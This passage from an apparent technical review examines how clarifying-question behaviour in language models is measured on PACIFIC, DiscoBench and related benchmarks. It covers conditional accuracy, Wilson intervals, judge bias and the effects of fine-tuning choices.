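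Part of the gap may come from arithmetic. The 2022 system wrote out a formula, such as (88 − 105) ÷ 105, and a program calculated the result. The dialogues that Su and Healey print show only the final numbers, so their models probably had to do the arithmetic themselves. About 42% of PACIFIC's final answers require arithmetic, so giving the models a calculator might fix more failures than teaching them when to ask.

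### How much each half could gain

In Stanford lecture slides on machine learning, Ng recommends finding the weak part of a system by replacing its components with perfect ones and seeing how much accuracy improves. His example is a face-recognition system with 85% accuracy. Perfect background removal raises this only to 85.1%, but adding perfect face detection raises it to 91%, so face detection is the better component to work on.

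The counts allow a similar calculation for asking and answering. Suppose that Llama always took the right action but answered no better than before. Its final accuracy would be:

(320 × 0.284 + 1,342 × 0.380) ÷ 1,662 = 36.2%

If it instead kept its present policy but answered perfectly after every right action, its final accuracy would equal its action accuracy, 92.8%. Perfect answering can also apply to only one type of turn:

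| What becomes perfect | Llama's final accuracy | Qwen's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0% | 31.0% |
| The decision to ask or answer | 36.2% | 32.3% |
| Answers after justified questions | 43.4% | 42.3% |
| Direct answers to clear requests | 83.4% | 82.5% |
| All answers after the right action | 92.8% | 93.7% |

Perfect answers after clarification would add 9.4 percentage points to Llama's final accuracy, and perfect answers to clear requests would add 49.4. The second gain is larger partly because PACIFIC has about four times as many unambiguous turns as ambiguous ones. On ambiguous turns alone, a perfect policy would raise Llama's final accuracy from 19.4% to 28.4%, and perfect answering would raise it to 68.1%. Su and Healey's conclusion would therefore suit a product whose users mostly send ambiguous requests.

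A perfect policy gains so little because the model can still answer wrongly after taking the right action. The policy would correct all 120 of Llama's wrong actions, but at current success rates only about 36 of those turns would end in a correct answer. If Llama always answered correctly after taking the right action, correcting the same 120 actions would add 7.2 points instead of 2.2. Better judgment about when to ask therefore helps more as the model's answering improves.

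The perfect-policy figure assumes that Llama would do as well on the 102 ambiguous turns it missed as on the 218 it caught, but the missed turns could well be harder. One could test this directly by giving the model the gold clarifying question and reply on all 320 turns and scoring its answers. This would also keep badly worded questions from lowering the score.

### Rates that depend on very few turns

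Before tuning, both models had a conditional final accuracy of 0% on ambiguous turns, but those rates were based on only one justified question from Llama and 17 from Qwen. The later figures of 28.4% and 18.0% are therefore weak evidence of a great improvement. Su and Healey report the rates without these counts.

A confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the observed result. The usual formula for a 95% interval, where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of cases, is:

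*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

When *p* is 0, this gives 0 ± 0, as if a single wrong answer proved that the model could never be right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for small tests, including the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*), with *z* = 1.96

They tested the methods on simulated models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval stayed close to 95% even on very small tests. For Su and Healey's models, it gives:

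| Model | Correct answers after justified questions | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before tuning | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0% to 79.3% |
| Llama after tuning | 62 of 218 | 28.4% | 22.9% to 34.8% |
| Qwen before tuning | 0 of 17 | 0% | 0% to 18.4% |
| Qwen after tuning | 41 of 228 | 18.0% | 13.5% to 23.5% |

The untuned Llama got its only case wrong, which is almost no evidence about how well it answers after asking, because a model with the tuned Llama's success rate would also get a single case wrong 72% of the time. The untuned Qwen got all 17 of its cases wrong, which is somewhat more informative, because a model with the tuned Qwen's success rate would do that only about 3% of the time.

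Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. This would exclude Llama's single case and barely include Qwen's 17. Arawjo describes this rough cutoff as only loosely based on simulations, but a rule like it would keep a 0% based on one case out of a results table.

The tuned models asked enough justified questions for a rough comparison. The interval for the difference between them runs from about 3 to 18 percentage points in Llama's favour, even though their separate intervals overlap slightly. However, the models asked on different sets of turns, and Llama's may have been easier. A fairer comparison would use only the turns where both asked, of which there must be at least 126.

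Narrowing Llama's interval to about 3 points on either side would take roughly 870 justified questions. PACIFIC's validation and test sets together contain only 590 ambiguous turns, so even a model that asked a question at every one of them would produce too few.

Related questions make the estimates even less certain. PACIFIC's validation turns come from 278 conversations, each about one document, so a model that misreads a table may get several answers wrong. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups stayed accurate at every test size. Grouping probably matters more for unambiguous turns, which average nearly five per conversation, than for ambiguous ones, which average just over one.

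None of these intervals allow for mistakes by the judge model. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on a judge's raw verdicts, even when the judge usually agrees with people, and recommends having people mark a random sample of the same answers to estimate the judge's bias. In its simplest form, the correction is:

Corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

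Suppose people re-marked 40 of Llama's 218 answers and found that GPT-4o had accepted four wrong ones and rejected one right one. The measured accuracy on the sample would be 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5 points too high, and correcting for this would lower Llama's rate from 28.4% to 20.9%. That would remove most of Llama's lead over Qwen if GPT-4o had judged Qwen's answers without bias, so the sample should include answers from both models. The corrected rate would also need a wider interval, because a sample of 40 gives only a rough estimate of the bias.

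### When the mix of turns changes

A model that learns to ask also changes which turns count towards its conditional final accuracy. The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on the two types of turn, and the weights depend on how often the model took the right action on each:

Overall conditional final accuracy = share of right actions that were questions × accuracy after those questions + share that were direct answers × accuracy of those answers

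The tuned Llama's overall score is 0.141 × 0.284 + 0.859 × 0.380 = 0.366. Before tuning, only one of the model's 1,341 right actions was a question, so its overall score was almost the same as its score on clear requests.

| Conditional final accuracy | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unambiguous turns | 31.9% | 38.0% | 6.1 |
| Llama, all turns | 31.9% | 36.6% | 4.7 |
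| Qwen, unambiguous turns | 23.5% | 35.7% | 12.2 |
| Qwen, all turns | 23.2% | 33.1% | 9.9 |

The overall figures understate how much the models improved at answering clear requests, because tuning added more than 200 ambiguous turns to the score, and both models do worse on these than on clear ones. The score can even fall when a model improves. If Llama always took the right action, with its current accuracy on each type of turn, it would give more correct answers, but its overall conditional final accuracy would drop from 36.6% to 36.2%.

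A higher overall score can also hide lower accuracy after justified questions. Su and Healey's version of Llama with written explanations scored 48.2% overall, compared with 36.6% for the ordinary tuned model. The gain came entirely from clear requests, where the model with explanations scored 56.6%. After justified questions, the problem Su and Healey set out to study, it was right only 12.7% of the time, less than half the ordinary tuned model's 28.4%.

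The choice of questions can also reverse a comparison between systems. *MARO* (2026) tested ways of answering questions about Korean policy reports. On the 90 questions answerable from the reports, two systems scored about 0.10 higher than a third on a scale from 0 to 2. When the average also included ten unanswerable questions, both fell slightly below the third system, which refused all ten and got full credit. The differences over all 100 questions were small enough to be due to chance. The third system also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each run, which can't be seen from the overall average.

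Papers should therefore report conditional final accuracy separately for ambiguous and unambiguous turns. It would be even better to report three counts for each type: all turns, turns with the right action, and turns with both the right action and a correct final answer. Readers could then calculate every score in this section or reweight the results to match their own users.

### Counting every conversation with a question

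Chen et al. and Li et al. report a similarly named score, post-clarification F1. It is the average F1 of the final answers in all conversations where the model asked at least one question, whether or not asking was the right action.

Unlike conditional final accuracy, this measure includes conversations with needless questions and excludes all direct answers, even correct ones. It also gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the gold answer, so the identity doesn't apply to it.

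Needless questions can dominate post-clarification F1 because most of PACIFIC's turns are unambiguous. Li and colleagues' main model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, asked a question on 87.3% of ambiguous turns and 26.0% of unambiguous ones. About 16% of turns were ambiguous, so per 1,000 turns it asked roughly 140 justified questions and 218 needless ones. About six in ten of the conversations used to compute its post-clarification F1 therefore needed no clarification.

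Li and colleagues also trained two other models with the same method. The last two columns below are derived from the rates they print:

| Base model | Ask recall | False-ask rate | Post-clarification F1 | Share of questions that were needless | Possible F1 after justified questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 | 61% | 0.41 to 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.3% | 3.1% | 0.749 | 17% | 0.70 to 0.90 |
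| Zephyr-7B | 71.2% | 4.4% | 0.686 | 24% | 0.58 to 0.91 |

The final column shows how poorly the score measures performance on ambiguous turns. If Qwen answered perfectly after every needless question, its average F1 after justified questions could be as low as 0.41 and its overall score would still be 0.768. Gemma's range of possible F1 after justified questions is much narrower because most of its questions were justified. Qwen has the higher post-clarification F1, but Gemma could still be better at using the replies it needed.

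Li and colleagues also report that, late in training, their model scored higher on conversations where it asked a question than on those where it answered directly. They take this as a sign that it asks when asking is productive. In the main results, however, the finished Qwen model scored lower when it asked. Its F1 was 0.795 over all conversations and 0.768 over those with a question, so it must have scored about 0.81 when it answered directly. Neither result is strong evidence about whether asking helped, because the two groups contain different requests. A better test would compare answers to the same requests with and without the user's reply.

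Changing only the prompt can also change the set of conversations. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on PACIFIC with a standard prompt and with one that spelled out the two actions. With the second prompt, post-clarification F1 fell from 49.7 to 29.5, but F1 over all final answers rose from 58.7 to 61.4.

The drop may have occurred because the second prompt made Gemini ask much more often. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply about 167 justified and 7 needless questions with the standard prompt, and about 263 justified and 105 needless questions with the second. The two post-clarification scores therefore average over very different sets of conversations. The drop could mean that Gemini asked worse questions, that it asked about harder requests, or that the needless questions made its final answers worse, and the score doesn't show which.

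Tests that let a model decline to answer have a similar pair of scores. *SimpleQA*, a set of short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), is scored by the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The first score equals the second multiplied by the share of questions attempted. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) uses both scores to check whether a method for reducing made-up answers also makes a model refuse too often. Like post-clarification F1, the second score depends on what the model chose to do, regardless of whether that choice was right.

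*When Search Agents Should Ask* also counts every occasion on which an agent asked, but it separates the useful questions from the rest. It reports the share of these occasions on which the agent asked the right question, and the share on which it asked the right question and then moved on to the next stage of its search. Dividing the second share by the first gives the agent's success rate after a right question, which is much closer to conditional final accuracy on ambiguous turns. For example, if an agent asked the right question on 60% of occasions and moved on after doing so on 45% of occasions, its success rate after a right question was 75%.

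When a model hardly ever asks needless questions, its post-clarification score is nearly the same as its conditional final accuracy on ambiguous turns. Chen and colleagues' tuned Zephyr hardly ever asked needlessly on AmbigSQL, so its 50.7% success rate after asking is a fair measure of how well it used the replies. A paper that reports post-clarification F1 on PACIFIC should at least state how many of the questions included in that score were justified and how many were needless.

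## Telling a bad question from a bad answer

Suppose the user asks for "net sales from cream and other" and the model replies "Which product category are you asking about?" The user has already named the product but not the year. Because the turn is ambiguous, the model still gets credit for the right action. Su and Healey's simulated user would then return "irrelevant", and the model would have to answer without knowing the year. If its answer is wrong, it counts the same under conditional final accuracy as if the model had learned the year and then copied the wrong row of the table.

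### Three steps instead of two

An evaluator can separate these failures by also scoring whether the question asked for the missing detail. If a wrong question always leads to a wrong answer, then:

Final accuracy on ambiguous turns = ask recall × share of questions that were right × accuracy after a right question

The last two factors multiply to give conditional final accuracy on ambiguous turns, which is 28.4% for the tuned Llama and 18.0% for the tuned Qwen. Many combinations give the same product:

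| Share of questions that were right | Llama's accuracy after a right question | Qwen's accuracy after a right question |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28.4% | 18.0% |
| 75% | 37.9% | 24.0% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 36.0% |
| 30% | 94.8% | 59.9% |

Su and Healey mention that a model may ask the wrong clarifying question, but they don't report how often theirs did. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the models asked bad questions or used the replies badly, or which model used replies better. If all of Llama's questions were right and only half of Qwen's were, Qwen would be better at using replies, at 36.0% to Llama's 28.4%.

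Bad questions could also explain why both models did worse on ambiguous turns than on clear ones. Llama answered correctly after 62 of its 218 questions (28.4%), while 38.0% of its direct answers to clear requests were correct. That gap would disappear if about 55 of the questions (25%) asked about the wrong thing and led to no correct answers, because 62 of the remaining 163 is 38.0%. Qwen's gap, 18.0% against 35.7%, would disappear if about half of its questions did the same. These shares are rough because the models asked so few questions. The 95% intervals for the 28.4% and 18.0% scores put the share between 8% and 40% for Llama and between 34% and 62% for Qwen.

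A model can also guess correctly after asking a wrong question. If that happened a tenth of the time, 34% of Llama's questions and 69% of Qwen's would have to be wrong to fully explain the gaps. Qwen's figure seems high for a model fine-tuned on PACIFIC's rather formulaic questions, so it probably had some other problem on ambiguous turns as well.

Su and Healey conclude that "understanding and correctly interpreting the user's response is the critical gap". This may be true, but their scores don't test it. Their conversation logs could be used to test it, because counting the "irrelevant" replies would show what share of the questions were wrong, though the count would also include any sensible questions that GPT-4o rejected.

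PACIFIC's score for question writing measures shared wording, so it can't replace this count. "Which product category are you asking about?" shares five words with "Which year are you asking about?" and would get a token-overlap F1 of 0.77, even though it asks for the wrong detail.

### Scoring the question itself

DiscoBench, the benchmark introduced in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, records whether each question the agent asks is right. It has 211 web research tasks, mostly in Chinese, each split into a chain of sub-questions. The researchers made 463 of the sub-questions ambiguous. In one, the agent has to find out whom a footballer replaced as a substitute in March or April 2018. The footballer came on in two matches during that period, replacing a different teammate each time. If the agent asks which match the user means, the simulated user gives the date and the agent can search again.

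In these results for five of the agents, the last column is derived from the published rates, and the first is an estimate based mainly on the published F1 scores:

| Model | Asked the right question, as a share of ambiguous sub-questions reached | Share of questions that were right | Solved the sub-question after a right question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 49% | 87.8% | 93.6% |
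| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | about 47% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 33% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | about 25% | 78.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | about 9% | 94.7% | 94.5% |

These agents mostly failed by not asking. Gemini asked the right question on only about half of the ambiguous sub-questions it reached, but when it did, it nearly always solved them. MiniMax asked almost nine times as many questions as Qwen and did worse at both later steps, although Qwen's high rates are based on fewer than 20 questions. The middle column also counts needless questions as wrong, so it somewhat understates how often the agents' questions were right when something was missing.

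Su and Healey describe nearly the opposite. Their models were much smaller and older, and PACIFIC often requires arithmetic after the reply, whereas a DiscoBench agent mainly needs to search again with a better clue. The weakest step therefore depends on both the model and the task.

In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with 518 requests based on real searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and removed details such as the time or place. Each model then had to ask one, two or three questions about every request, so it had no choice about whether to ask. The simulated user could see the full request but gave only the detail the model asked for, or "unknown" if the full request didn't contain it. For example, if the full request was for the best European universities for a master's degree in AI, a question about the region would get "Europe" and a question about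 fees would get "unknown".

Another model rewrote the request using only these replies, and a search agent called WebDancer tried to answer the rewritten version. The score, from 0 to 100, is the weighted share of facts from an earlier search with the full request that WebDancer also found. Without clarification, the score was 19.4.

| Model asking the questions | "Unknown" after one question | Score with one question | No usable reply after three questions | Score with three questions |
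|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 26.5 | 18.9% | 26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.9 | 29.5% | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1% | 25.9 | 41.3% | 27.1 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 68.0% | 23.5 | 39.4% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.0% | 22.5 | 41.7% | 26.2 |

About two thirds of single questions got no usable information. Location questions did worst, getting "unknown" replies 75% to 87% of the time, and they made up half of Gemini's questions. The simulated user's rule is part of the reason, since a real person usually knows which city they mean even if they didn't type it.

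A usable reply may still not help much. Gemini got the reply "unknown" more often than Qwen but scored over 3 points higher. With three questions instead of one, GPT-5.2 was far less likely to get no usable reply, but its score didn't rise. GPT-5.2's results don't fit very well with Huang and colleagues' claim that information gain is the main bottleneck. ERNIE improved the most, but the same model played the user, rewrote the requests and scored the answers, which may have favoured its questions.

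When a request leaves several things open, a model can ask sensible questions and still miss the one that matters. "Which districts had the most withdrawals?" could mean the number of withdrawals or the total amount withdrawn. A model might ask how to handle ties, get a correct reply, and then rank the districts by the wrong quantity.

Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, looked for this in requests that a model has to turn into short data-analysis programs. The model first listed its questions. A second model answered most of them with the help of the reference program, and the first model then wrote its own program. Accuracy rose for all 12 models, for example from 72.4% to 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four of the models, an automated judge assigned each remaining error to the earliest stage at which something went wrong:

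| Model | Errors examined | Never asked the decisive question | Asked, but the reply was inadequate | Had the information, but wrote a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 404 | 38.6% | 27.2% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 67.2% | 9.6% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 340 | 62.4% | 12.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 281 | 72.2% | 13.5% | 14.2% |

The percentages need to be read alongside the error counts. Gemini never asked the decisive question in 203 cases and Qwen3-Max in 156, so Gemini was somewhat worse at this step. But Qwen3-Max made 248 later errors and Gemini only 78, which is much of the reason that failing to ask accounts for 38.6% of Qwen3-Max's errors and 72.2% of Gemini's.

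Gemini usually asked one or two questions, while Qwen3-Max more often asked three or more. On the requests they got wrong, 88.8% of Gemini's questions concerned a choice that mattered in the reference program, but they covered only 66.5% of those choices. Qwen3-Max's figures were 81.6% and 82.4%. A score for whether each question is relevant would therefore favour Gemini, even though its questions missed more of the choices that mattered.

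Assigning errors to the earliest stage may also overstate the importance of the first column. If a model misses the decisive question and would have written a faulty program anyway, the error counts only as a missed question, even though asking it would not have fixed the program. The request also gave no clue about some of the missed choices, and the reference program's choice is only one person's idea of what the user wanted.

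### Each model chooses its own turns

Each model decides when to ask, so two models' conditional scores usually cover different turns, even when the question is scored separately. Suppose a model would correctly answer 80% of 50 easy requests and 20% of 50 hard ones after clarification. If it asks only about the easy ones, its conditional final accuracy is 80%. If it asks about all 100, that accuracy drops to 50%, although the model now gives 50 correct answers instead of 40.

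The bias can go in either direction. The requests a model asks about may be easy ones if it asks mainly when a year is obviously missing, but they are probably hard ones if it asks mainly when it has trouble interpreting a table.

On PACIFIC, the tuned Llama failed to ask on 102 of the 320 ambiguous turns. If it had asked on those too, its final accuracy on ambiguous turns would have been between 19.4%, if all the extra answers were wrong, and 51.3%, if all were right. Qwen's range is 12.8% to 41.6%. The ends of these ranges are extreme cases, but the ranges overlap so much that the results can't prove which model would do better if both always asked.

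Results on AmbigSQL show how much the choice of when to ask might matter. When the models decided when to ask and wrote their own questions, Gemini Ultra wrote a correct query 71.0% of the time and the smaller Gemini Pro 1.0 did so 55.3% of the time. Their action accuracies imply that Pro asked a clarifying question on at least 64% of the ambiguous requests, while Ultra may have done so on as few as 21%. When Chen and colleagues supplied the gold clarifying exchange for every ambiguous request, the scores rose to 77.0% for Ultra and 68.7% for Pro, and the gap shrank from 15.7 points to 8.3. Better questions could explain part of this change, since the gold exchange replaced the models' own questions as well as their choice of when to ask.

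DiscoBench tried to reduce the problem by comparing nine agents on the 146 ambiguous sub-questions that all of them reached, which prevents a weak agent from being judged only on the early parts of each task. On average, agents solved 93.4% of the sub-questions where they searched and then asked, and 56.5% of those where they guessed after three searches or fewer. But each agent chose which sub-questions to ask about, so the 37-point difference may not be the true benefit of asking.

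### Supplying the missing detail

The more reliable remedy is to intervene, giving every model the same information on every ambiguous turn. An evaluator can run the same requests in four ways:

| What the model gets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The ambiguous request, with a free choice to ask or answer | It may not ask, may ask the wrong question or may answer wrongly |
| The ambiguous request, with an instruction to ask | It may ask the wrong question or answer wrongly |
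| The ambiguous request, the gold question and the gold reply | It may misread the reply or make an ordinary mistake |
| The full request in one message | It may make an ordinary mistake, such as dividing by the wrong year |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows shows how well a model combines a reply with an earlier request. Su and Healey attribute most failures to weakness in this skill. PACIFIC suits this test because complete versions of its ambiguous questions already exist.

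AmbigSQL's test falls somewhere between those two rows. The gold exchange raised the success rate of Gemini Ultra, a model from early 2024, from 31.2% to 77.0%. But the user's reply in that exchange states the whole request clearly, so the model could ignore everything before it. The test therefore shows that the missing detail matters a great deal, but not whether a model can use a short reply such as "Frozen kefir".

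In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) ran a similar comparison on 250 software bug reports and feature requests. They used GPT-5 to remove certain kinds of information, such as error messages or steps to reproduce a bug. One model then asked questions in a single round, a simulated user answered from the full report, and a separate coding agent tried to fix the software. The coding agent stayed the same throughout, so differences in the results come mainly from the questions.

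| What the coding agent got | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Share of questions the full report could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incomplete report | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| Replies to GPT-5 nano's questions | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| Replies to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| Replies to the trained asker's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| The full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

The trained asker is a model with 8 billion parameters that the researchers rewarded for asking better questions. Its questions recovered 14.4 of the 19.2 points lost when information was missing, or 75%. The researchers report 88% because they divide the score with its questions (36.8) by the score with full information (41.6). By that measure, an agent that got no clarification would already score 54%. The trained asker leads GPT-5 by only three tasks out of 250, so its clearer advantage is that it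 needed two fewer questions.

The full report also puts a limit on what better questions could achieve. The coding agent failed on 146 of the 250 tasks even with all the information, and with perfect questions it would have solved only about 12 more than it did with the trained asker's.

That limit varies a lot between models. On versions of the DiscoBench tasks without the ambiguity, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 81.0%, which removed about two thirds of its failures, while MiniMax-M2.7's rose from 16.1% to 42.9%, which removed about a third. MiniMax would need to get better at research before clarification could help it as much.

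An evaluator can also let the model decide when to ask and change only the replies it receives. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 48 computer tasks by calculation, without simulating a user. Whenever an agent asked for clarification, the paper replaced its result with that agent's average result on the fully specified version of the task. This assumes that any question, however poor, recovers all the missing information.

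Even so, most of the loss in success remained after the estimated gains. When the task's goal was missing, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, compared with 76.5% for fully specified tasks. When a restriction was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, success rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because the agents seldom asked what they were allowed to do.

Supplying the missing information can't show whether a model would have noticed the gap or found the right question itself. A model might also handle a gold question differently from one it wrote. The gold reply is always true and relevant, whereas a real user may misunderstand the question or not know the answer. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, uses a truthful simulated user to test whether the missing information is enough when an agent receives it perfectly, and warns against treating the result as an estimate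 of performance in real use. The simulated user replies only once, so the test may also understate what a longer conversation could recover.

These tests also end at the answer, so no user has to decide whether to trust it. People in *Is That Clear?* felt better understood and more satisfied after clarifying questions, and they checked the result less. Two models could therefore be equally accurate after a gold exchange but leave users with different numbers of unnoticed mistakes, if one model's errors are easier to spot.

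## Supervised fine-tuning for the decision

In supervised fine-tuning, the model takes the table, the accompanying text and the dialogue so far as input and learns to reproduce the annotator's next reply, whether that reply is a question or an answer. There is no separate step for learning when to ask.

### How the decision enters the training

For the request about cream, the input is the table and the conversation up to "What is net sales from cream and other?", and the target is "Which year are you asking about?" Training makes that target more probable. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, fine-tuned models to respond to ambiguous questions with a request for clarification. Their loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a sum over the tokens of the target reply:

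Loss = − sum over reply tokens of log P(token | input and earlier reply tokens)

The table and the user's words affect the probabilities, but the model gets no credit for predicting them.

Suppose the model gives "Which" a 2% probability as its opening word because it is more likely to start with a figure. That word adds −ln 0.02 = 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 90%, the word adds only 0.1. The rest of the question is fairly predictable after "Which", so the first word or two mostly determine whether the model asks.

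The loss has no separate term for whether the model asks or answers. A model that prefers "What year do you mean?" has a higher loss if the annotator worded the question differently, even though both wordings would serve the user equally well.

Supervised fine-tuning moves the model's probability of opening with a question towards the share of similar turns on which the annotators asked. If the model always picks the likelier opening, it will ask roughly when that share is above a half. This rule gives missed and needless questions equal weight, which may partly explain why the tuned Llama missed 102 questions and asked only 18 needless ones. A developer who considers a missed question five times as bad as a needless one could, without retraining, add up the probabilities of the openings that begin a question and have the model ask when the total exceeds 17%.

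The model learns to use replies in the same way. On the next turn, the input includes the annotator's question and the user's reply, "in 2018 and 2019 respectively", and the target is the two figures. The model is never trained to answer after a question of its own, which may be worse than the annotator's.

Su and Healey trained all the parameters of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. They trained for eight epochs, or passes through the PACIFIC data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 1 × 10⁻⁵. Both models went from almost never asking to asking on about 70% of ambiguous turns, but most of their final answers were still wrong.

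### Adding synthetic turns

Su and Healey then tried to improve the training data by having GPT-4o extend each conversation with new turns. About 70% of the added turns contained an ambiguous request, a clarifying question, the user's reply and an answer. The rest contained a clear request and a direct answer.

| Added turns per conversation | Llama's ask recall | Llama's accuracy after justified questions | Llama's final accuracy | Qwen's final accuracy |
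|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 28.4% | 34.0% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 30.3% | 38.0% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 29.8% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| 7 | 74.7% | 33.5% | 40.6% | 35.1% |
| 9 | 78.8% | 34.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

The first added turn helped most, giving Llama 67 more correct answers on the 1,662 validation turns, but 52 of these were answers to clear requests and only 15 followed a clarifying question. Further turns brought small, uneven gains. Su and Healey do not describe any check of GPT-4o's answers, so the models may have learned wrong figures from some of the added examples.

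They also kept the number of added turns at three and varied the share of those turns with a clarifying question from 10% to 90%. PACIFIC's own conversations contain about 0.9 clarifying questions each, so the total per training conversation tripled, from about 1.2 to 3.6. Llama's ask recall barely changed, from 75.3% at the lowest share to 75.6% at the highest. Qwen's was 75.0% at the lowest share and 79.4% at the highest, but dipped to 70.0% in between. Neither model's false-ask rate exceeded 2.3%.

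The models seem to have learned which requests call for a question. If they had mainly learned how often to ask, the extra questions should have made them ask more. Alternatively, GPT-4o's turns, which always come at the end of a conversation, may look too different from the real turns to influence the models much.

Su and Healey also found that it mattered little which model wrote the extra turns, and Llama's final accuracy did vary little, from 35.8% to 37.2% across four other writers. But its ask recall ranged from 70.0% with turns by Gemini Pro to 80.6% with turns by Gemini Flash, so the choice of writer may matter more for the decision to ask than for final accuracy.

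### Adding written reasons

The version of Llama with written explanations came from another variation. GPT-4o read each conversation, including the gold replies, and wrote one sentence on why the assistant had asked or answered. Su and Healey call these sentences reasoning traces. They trained Llama with them and tested it both with and without traces for the test conversations:

| Llama's training and test | Ask recall | False-ask rate | Accuracy after justified questions | Accuracy of justified direct answers | Final accuracy |
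|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.1% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 38.0% | 34.0% |
| Trained with traces, tested without | 69.1% | 11.7% | 14.0% | 32.5% | 25.0% |
| Trained with traces, tested with them | 95.6% | 3.1% | 12.7% | 56.6% | 46.6% |

The traces probably revealed whether to ask or answer. In Su and Healey's prompt for GPT-4o, the example replies are labeled "ask" and "answer". The example trace for the cream request includes the facts that the table has different values for 2018 and 2019 and that the user did not specify a year. A model that reads this trace has little left to decide, and it also learns what to ask about.

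Some traces also contain the answer. When the user asks how many product categories there are, the example trace is "The context lists six distinct categories." Part of the increase from 38.0% to 56.6% on clear requests may therefore come from copying.

It is harder to explain why accuracy after a question fell so low. With traces, Llama asked 306 justified questions instead of 218, but gave only 39 correct answers after them instead of 62. If the traces specified what to ask, bad questions are an unlikely cause. Its accuracy after asking was also about the same with traces at test time (12.7%) as without them (14.0%). Perhaps Llama got a trace for the ambiguous request but none for the answer after the user's reply. This is a guess, because Su and Healey don't describe this step.

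A fairer test would have the model write its own reason before each reply, without seeing the gold reason. GPT-4o's output format puts the reason after the reply, where it can't influence the decision because a language model generates text from left to right.

### Why fine-tuning results conflict

Chen and colleagues found that a few conversations were enough to teach the decision. Their fine-tuned Zephyr reached a macro F1 of 69.0 with 50 PACIFIC conversations, 82.3 with 100 and 86.9 with 250. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on about 1,300 conversations, and their models never asked at all. The ask recall for Zephyr in this table follows from the published accuracy and F1 scores:

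| | Su and Healey | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Zephyr-7B | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B |
| Conversations | Presumably PACIFIC's whole training set | 50, 100 or 250 | About 1,300, selected |
| Target | The annotator's question or answer | The annotator's question or answer, with sums written out | Tagged steps for thinking, clarifying and answering |
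| Length of training | 8 epochs | Up to 8 epochs | 84 updates |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Best of 1 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ask recall afterwards | 68% and 71% | About 34%, 68% and 75% | 0% |

The amount of data can't explain the conflict, since Li and colleagues used five times as many conversations as Chen and colleagues did in their largest run. The choice of model probably isn't the cause either, because Su and Healey's Qwen2.5-7B learned to ask.

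Training length may matter. Chen and colleagues' 250 conversations contain 1,923 training examples, so eight epochs in batches of four come to about 3,850 updates, while Li and colleagues used 84. But Li and colleagues don't give the batch size for this stage. If it was 32, the size they used later, their model processed about 2,700 examples, slightly fewer than Zephyr did when trained on 50 conversations. The Zephyr model trained on 50 conversations still asked on about a third of ambiguous turns.

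The format is another possible explanation. In Li and colleagues' data, the model writes its thoughts first and then starts either a clarifying or an answering step. Because the choice comes in the middle of a longer text, it makes up a smaller part of the loss than it does when the reply starts with "Which" or a number.

The choice of training conversations could matter even more. Li and colleagues describe theirs as clarification conversations but don't report how many contain a question. Before fine-tuning, the same Qwen model often asked a question when the prompt gave it the option. Fine-tuning removed that habit, which suggests that most of the training examples contained direct answers instead.

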